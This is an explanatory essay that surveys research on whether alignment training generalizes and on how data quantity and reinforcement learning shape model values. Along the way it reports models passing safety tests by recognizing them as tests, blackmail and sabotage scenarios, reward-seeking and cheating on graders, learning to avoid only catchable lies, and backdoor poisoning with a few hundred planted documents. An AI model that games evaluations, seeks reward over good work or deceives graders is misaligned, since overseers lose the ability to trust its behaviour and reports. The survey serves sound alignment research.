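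Both assessments can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues' results show that some alignment training generalizes well, whereas Lindsey's statement is about how often it does. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many versions of their datasets and call this one of the most important parts of the work. They chose among the versions largely by their results on the blackmail and sabotage tests, so the best scores partly reflect selection. The broader audit is better evidence because it wasn't the main basis for choosing. A developer who has no good test of a value can't select a dataset this way, and may end up with one that resembles the plain refusals.

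A model can also do well on tests without having generalized. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that a model with "brittle alignment to specific cases" would pass the kind of tests Anthropic ran on Claude 4. Such a model would have effectively memorized the tested situations as exceptions and kept its bad tendencies everywhere else. According to nostalgebraist, this was already happening, since users could easily get around Claude 4's harmlessness.

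A model can also pass a test by recognizing that it is a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda says that Sonnet 4.5 scored zero for misalignment on Anthropic's tests because it had realized that they were tests. Anthropic also trained this model on near-copies of the blackmail scenarios, so its excellent scores have at least two explanations that don't involve a principle. The models in the advice experiment couldn't have read about its scenarios, but they might still have recognized them as staged.

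More recent work offers some support for the optimistic side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer audits of conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

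These fixes clearly went beyond the exact questions in the benchmarks. However, a new benchmark for deception still tests deception, often in ways researchers have used before, so it may share more with the old one than the underlying reason. The title also calls the faults "well-characterized", meaning that people knew what they looked like and how to measure them. People lack that knowledge about a fault that first appears in an unfamiliar situation.

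A model's explanation of its decision would help if it reliably showed what had led to that decision. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' transcripts, a model trained on the advice data considers blackmail, rejects it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepts its shutdown. A model acting on a principle would write this, but so could a model that had learned to produce such passages in such situations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasons may leave out more of what drives its choices. This is one reason the interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring models' internal activity directly.

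## Whether the amount of data changes how values form

Most experiments on values vary the content of a model's training data, not the amount. If a developer trained the same kind of model on ten times as much similar text, it would almost certainly be more capable. It is much less clear whether its values would be better or more stable, and there is an argument that more training should reliably improve only its abilities.

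### Why more training may improve abilities but not values

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, starts from the observation that no training environment is quite what its designers imagine. Labels contain errors, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. The essay's argument goes roughly like this:

1. General abilities lower the loss in almost any environment, including a faulty one.
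2. Good values lower the loss only where the environment rewards what a well-meaning agent would do.
3. Real environments depart from this in countless small ways, so an agent with slightly different motives will often score a little better than a well-meaning one.
4. Training therefore selects reliably for ability but not for good values.

If a developer wants a model to memorize weather data but loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will be bad at reciting the weather but will still learn a great deal. Mistakes in training for values are less likely to have a useful result. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns to be agreeable and becomes no more sincere as a result. Even genuine empathy could lower a model's score if the model spent part of its reasoning on whether it should be doing ten million calculus problems in a row.

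More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Suppose graders like flattery slightly too much, so that a flattering answer scores 0.05 points more on average than an honest one, while individual scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Over $n$ answers, the advantage of flattery adds up to $0.05n$, but the random variation in the total grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio between them is

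$$\frac{0.05\,n}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.05\sqrt{n}.$$

With 100 answers the ratio is 0.5, so chance could easily hide the advantage. With 10,000 answers it is 5, and with a million it is 50. More scores from the same graders would therefore make flattery's advantage clearer.

The essay also explains why experience is less likely to correct a model's values than its skills. A model that had learned to want people to depend on it might notice this desire, but would judge it by the values it already had. People show the same difference. Someone whose adrenaline spikes before a maths exam will try to calm down, because the reaction gets in the way of something they want. Hardly anyone tries to correct a desire for sex that no longer leads to children, although that desire evolved because it led to reproduction.

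In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expected that AI systems would at some point start working well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment would not carry over when that happened.

If the Goodfire essay is right, neither a shortage of data nor overfitting is the main obstacle to good values. But it doesn't establish how much a well-meaning agent would lose. If worse motives gained 0.0001 points per answer instead of 0.05, their advantage would take 100 million answers to equal the random variation. A well-meaning model might also do its calculus problems wholeheartedly because it understood why its developers had set them. The essay considers a similar possibility, that a model could want to have the values its trainers intend, but argues that developers would first have to instil that wish cleanly enough for it to dominate.

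Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually does, which also limits the motives that training can produce. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate a rich-get-richer effect, in which patterns that are common at the start get more reinforcement and become even more common. A model that usually acts from good motives when reinforcement learning begins might keep them even if another motive would score slightly higher.

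### Predicting values and having them

The most common reply to the argument from loss is that predicting what people write requires knowing what they value, so this knowledge does lower the pretraining loss. Some researchers therefore think models learn human values during pretraining with almost no extra effort.

But a model that predicts text has to predict everyone who writes it. For a next passage $x$, the ideal prediction is a weighted average over possible authors $a$:

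$$p(x \mid \text{context}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{context})\; p(x \mid a, \text{context}).$$

More text makes the model better at inferring who is writing and predicting what that person will write next. The formula does not favour kind authors over cruel ones, so a model that matched it perfectly would continue a kind letter kindly and a threatening letter with threats, much as a good novelist can write a convincing murderer.

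Both sides can accept that the amount of pretraining could still matter. If more text gives the model a clearer concept of kindness, later training may need fewer examples to tie the model's actions to that concept.

Needing fewer examples would also help with the problem of faulty scores. If an expert spends ten minutes checking each example, 1,000 examples take about a month of full-time work, and a million take about 80 years. A developer who needs only 1,000 examples can therefore remove many mistakes that would survive in a larger set. In this way, a learner's sample efficiency could affect its values even if the argument from loss is correct. However, careful checking can't remove mistakes that the checkers share, and according to the Goodfire essay, trainers might not always recognise what a truly aligned model would do.

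### Studies that vary the amount of pretraining

If values depended on the share of the data that supports them, a larger training set would weaken the effect of any fixed set of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this for a much narrower behaviour. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and added a few documents intended to make each model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

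With 100 planted documents the attempt failed, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The result also held when the researchers kept the model size fixed and halved or doubled the usual amount of clean text, which suggests that larger models weren't simply offsetting the dilution by learning more from each example. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

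This counts a little against dilution as the reason OpenAI's aligned documents had so little effect in its larger model. If only the number of documents mattered, those 230,000 should have been enough. But a planted phrase hardly occurs in the rest of the data, so no other text teaches the model to respond to it differently, while examples of an honest assistant compete with millions of passages in which people lie and get away with it. Souly and colleagues measured a single planted reaction, not a value, and their result may not extend to dispositions that much of the other text also affects. In a related experiment, a planted phrase made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

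Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the bulk of the data pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and ask what happens when someone adds a small new dataset. Under their assumptions, the fit to each older dataset gets worse in inverse proportion to its size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}|\;\Delta_{\text{align}},$$

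where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much worse the model now fits it. They compare this to two springs in a row, where the weaker one stretches further. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3 million tokens of alignment data, a disturbance would damage the fit to the alignment data a million times as much. However, the derivation treats the datasets as if the model had learned them all together. In practice alignment data comes last, and the timing experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that a small late addition can do about as much as a larger one spread throughout training.

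Ji and colleagues tested models on two tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and replying safely to risky questions. They first fine-tuned the models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The models' scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models that had trained on more good examples started higher but fell faster, a tendency the researchers call rebound.

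They then compared versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more pretraining, the initial fall was faster and the later decline slower. They found the same pattern with increasing model size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. If this pattern holds more widely, good behaviour that comes from a small dataset may be easier to undo in larger models with more pretraining.

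The film reviews measure tone, which has little to do with values. The safety scores are more relevant, but they come from single replies and don't test whether a disposition holds across many kinds of situations.

There is another possible explanation for the rapid initial fall. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters of any kind. In small models, they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters after different amounts of pretraining. The longer a model had trained, the more its predictions suffered. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size had a similar effect. The loss after such a change is

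$$L_{\text{after}}(D) = L(D) + S(D),$$

where $L(D)$ is the base model's loss after $D$ tokens of pretraining and $S(D)$ is the damage from the change. As $D$ grows, $L$ falls but $S$ rises. Once $S$ rises faster than $L$ falls, further pretraining makes the final model worse.

This seems to have happened in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent on a science test. The two versions came from different points in a single training run, so their learning rates also differed. The researchers removed that difference in their experiments with smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, and still found the effect.

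Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, which nobody has shown, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17.5 trillion tokens, and the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 5,800 tokens per parameter, is already well past it.

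Springer and colleagues measured performance on tasks, not values. But greater sensitivity could explain, without any pull towards the original behaviour, why a few bad examples quickly undid the good behaviour that Ji and colleagues had trained. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a model to behave worse than its base version, then train it on good examples. If there is a pull towards the original behaviour, the model should improve quickly until it reaches the base model's level and slowly after that. There is no reason to expect that change in speed if sensitivity is the only cause.

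| Study | Amount of pretraining compared | Largest as a multiple of smallest | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens | 43, or 4 for models of equal size | One planted reaction |
| Ji and colleagues | 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens | 1.5 | Tone of film reviews and safety of replies |
| Springer and colleagues, small models | 4 billion to 128 billion tokens | 32 | Prediction and task performance |

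These ranges are tiny compared with the gap between how much a model reads and how much a person reads, which is at least several thousandfold. A study of values would have to train models of one size on, say, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens from the same sources. It could then give each model the same small set of examples of honest behaviour and test the models in situations unlike those examples. Until someone runs such a study, claims about how the amount of pretraining data affects values will rest mostly on indirect evidence.

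### More varied reinforcement learning

The amount of data may matter differently in later stages of training. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a mathematical study of reasoning ability, finds that fine-tuning works best with a few well-chosen, difficult examples, and that too many can weaken what a model learned in pretraining. But reinforcement learning keeps improving the model with more data, as long as the tasks aren't too hard. If so, developers have good reason to keep adding reinforcement learning tasks, which may also change the model's goals.

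*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

If a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, the same trick can earn reward at most 100 times. A habit of working out what the grader will reward might help in all 100 environments, so it could still earn reward up to 10,000 times.

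*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, explores the idea with a toy model. An AI can get high rewards without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training environment, as in a look-up table. A reward-seeker instead reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. *Physics of RL* examines how varied training must be before reward-seeking becomes dominant, given how rare it was at the start.

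A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter so much. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, starting from a small value $p_0$. Training can reinforce this reasoning only when it occurs, so its growth rate is proportional to $p$. Suppose there are $n$ environments, reward-seeking has a score advantage $g$ in each, and $c$ measures how much a gain in one environment carries over to the others. While $p$ is small,

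$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx n\,c\,g\,p^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} = \frac{1}{p_0} - n\,c\,g\,t.$$

Reward-seeking takes off when the right-hand side approaches zero, at time $1/(ncgp_0)$. If ordinary skill catches up and removes the advantage at time $T$, reward-seeking wins only if it takes off first, which requires

$$n > \frac{1}{c\,g\,T\,p_0}.$$

If $cgT$ is 20, a pattern that initially appears in 1 of every 1,000 attempts needs more than 50 environments, and a pattern that initially appears in 1 of every 10,000 needs more than 500. In the fuller simulations in *Physics of RL*, the boundary was also roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

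The result depends heavily on the assumption that thinking about reward gives the model an advantage. Honest, careful work also helps in many environments, and so does arithmetic, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. A variety of environments should favour all three over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking has a special advantage only where the grader rewards something other than good work, so better graders would reduce the risk. Another commenter wanted the essay's model to account for how hard each skill is to learn, which could change which one training favours. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve the reward-seeking approach to it.

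Even so, the idea complicates the hope that generalization will make models safer. With enough variety in the training data, a look-up table stops being practical and the model has to learn something general. It could learn to do the task properly, or it could learn to please whoever assigns the score.

Ordinary tests may not show which of the two a model has learned. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that notices it could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected answers into its code might refrain only because a grader would probably catch it. It would then be seeking reward without hacking. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes how a high reward for a behaviour reinforces the motive behind it as well as the skill. In Meinke's example, training would reward the model for not cheating and also strengthen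 the wrong reason for not cheating.

Some direct evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. This experiment comes closer to measuring values than the pretraining studies do, because it tests whose wishes the model puts first.

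vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. The project compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Perhaps Olmo's reinforcement learning was too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or perhaps something specific to OpenAI's training run caused it. Both experiments also varied how much reinforcement learning a model had, not how varied it was, so they don't test the prediction about variety.

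### How children learn moral rules from so few examples

Children learn moral rules from far less data than any of these models use. Parents give them many instructions, from "don't hit your sister" to "don't wear pyjamas to school", and seldom explain which are moral. Yet by about age four, many children treat hitting as wrong even if a teacher allows it, but think wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if there were no rule against it. Susan Dwyer argued in *Moral Competence* (1999) that explicit instruction can't explain this without a detailed account of how children extract distinctly moral rules from everything adults tell them.

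In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), John Mikhail makes a similar argument by analogy with language. Young children consider intentions when they compare two acts with the same result. Adults distinguish killing someone as a means from killing someone as a side effect, often without being able to state the principle they are using. Hardly anyone has been explicitly taught that principle. Mikhail concludes that people are born with some of the structure of moral judgement, as Noam Chomsky had argued for grammar.

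Shaun Nichols and colleagues replied in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that a good statistical learner could infer such distinctions from very little evidence. They apply the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. If several rules fit the examples, the learner should prefer the one that covers the fewest cases, and this preference should grow with every example. The reason is that a broad rule would probably have produced a wider range of examples. If a rule $h$ covers $|h|$ equally likely kinds of violation, the probability of a particular series of $n$ violations is

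$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n},$$

provided that they all break the rule. If any of them doesn't, the probability is zero.

For example, a child may be unsure whether a family rule means "don't put toys on the stairs" or "don't let there be toys on the stairs". Suppose there are 4 kinds of situation in which someone puts a toy there and 8 in which someone fails to remove one. The narrow rule covers 4 kinds of violation and the broad rule covers all 12. Each time a parent objects to a toy that somebody put on the stairs, the odds for the narrow rule triple.

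| Violations the child hears about | Narrow against broad, starting even | Narrow against broad, starting at 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 10 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

Five examples are enough to make the narrow rule much more likely, even for a child who at first strongly expected the broad one. One complaint about a toy that someone had failed to pick up would rule out the narrow rule.

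Nichols and colleagues tested this on adults, who read a few examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. When all the examples were things that someone had done, participants tended to infer that the rule didn't cover merely allowing the same outcome. The researchers also point out that parents correct young children mostly for things the children did. This could help explain, without appealing to an innate principle, why many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it.

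A child who has never considered the difference between doing and allowing can't compare the two rules, so the account needs something else to supply them. The calculation also assumes that the examples are a random sample of violations, but small children may hear few complaints about failing to pick things up because nobody expects it of them. A child who understood this would have less reason to prefer the narrow rule.

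The size principle can also lead a learner to a bad rule. For example, a learner might be choosing between "never deceive people" and "never tell a lie that someone could catch". A parent or grader can object only to lies they catch, so every example fits both rules. If half of all lies could be caught, each example doubles the odds in favour of the second rule, which is narrower and worse. After ten examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024. A learner that takes into account that people can't object to lies they never discover would avoid this mistake. But no number of examples could help that learner distinguish the two rules, just as no number of conversations could help someone tell the honest adviser from the schemer. The learner's choice would then depend on what it already believed or cared about.

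### What the learner starts with

Children face this problem too, since parents can only scold them for lies they catch. Some children conclude that they should avoid getting caught, rather than avoid lying. But most grow up at least somewhat reluctant to lie even when nobody would find out, and neither the number of examples nor the size principle explains why.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might learn as brains do, thinks innate drives play a large part in forming human values. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) argues that people learn most of their knowledge within a lifetime, but their genes specify what the brain finds rewarding. Some of these rewards are social. People tend to feel bad when a friend suffers and good when someone they admire would approve of them. Culture then influences whom they admire and what they feel proud of. Moral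 instruction works on most children partly because they already care what other people feel and think.

On this view, the child and the statistical learner need different things from the same examples. The size principle helps the child work out the rule, and the drives give a reason to follow it. A language model can probably infer most human rules from its training text, but training on that text doesn't by itself give it a reason to follow them.

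Two comparisons between people support Byrnes. By Frank's estimates, a 20-year-old from a talkative home who reads a lot has taken in about 13 times as many words as one from a quiet home who doesn't read. There is no obvious sign that the first is more decent, though the other may still have learned plenty about how to treat people by watching them. The second comparison is with people with psychopathy, who have usually heard about as much moral language as anyone else. They often know the rules well but feel little concern for others. Psychopathy also has environmental causes, so this comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of innate drives, but it does show that a person can understand moral rules without being moved by them.

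It may be roughly right that people's values depend on what they start with and not on the amount of data they learn from, but for models the two are hard to separate. Before pretraining, a model's parameters are close to random, and it has nothing like compassion. By the time post-training begins, it has acquired a detailed knowledge of human life and a repertoire of characters from the data. Geodesic uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for the alignment-related properties a model has acquired by the time heavy reinforcement learning starts. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, 1 percent of added text was enough to change how base models chose, so what a model brings to its later training depends partly on the text developers trained it on.

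Reward in reinforcement learning is the closest thing a model has to an innate drive, but it works differently. A person's drives operate all the time and in every kind of situation, even when they are alone. Someone who tells a successful lie may still feel guilty, and the guilt can change what they do next time. A model usually gets rewards only during training, largely for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The rewards come from a grader that can judge only what it sees. After training, most deployed models keep the same parameters however they behave.

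A developer could add many more graded conversations about honesty and still have a reward of this kind. Byrnes is trying to work out how the brain produces compassion and the desire for approval, in enough detail that someone could build similar drives into an AI, which nobody yet knows how to do.
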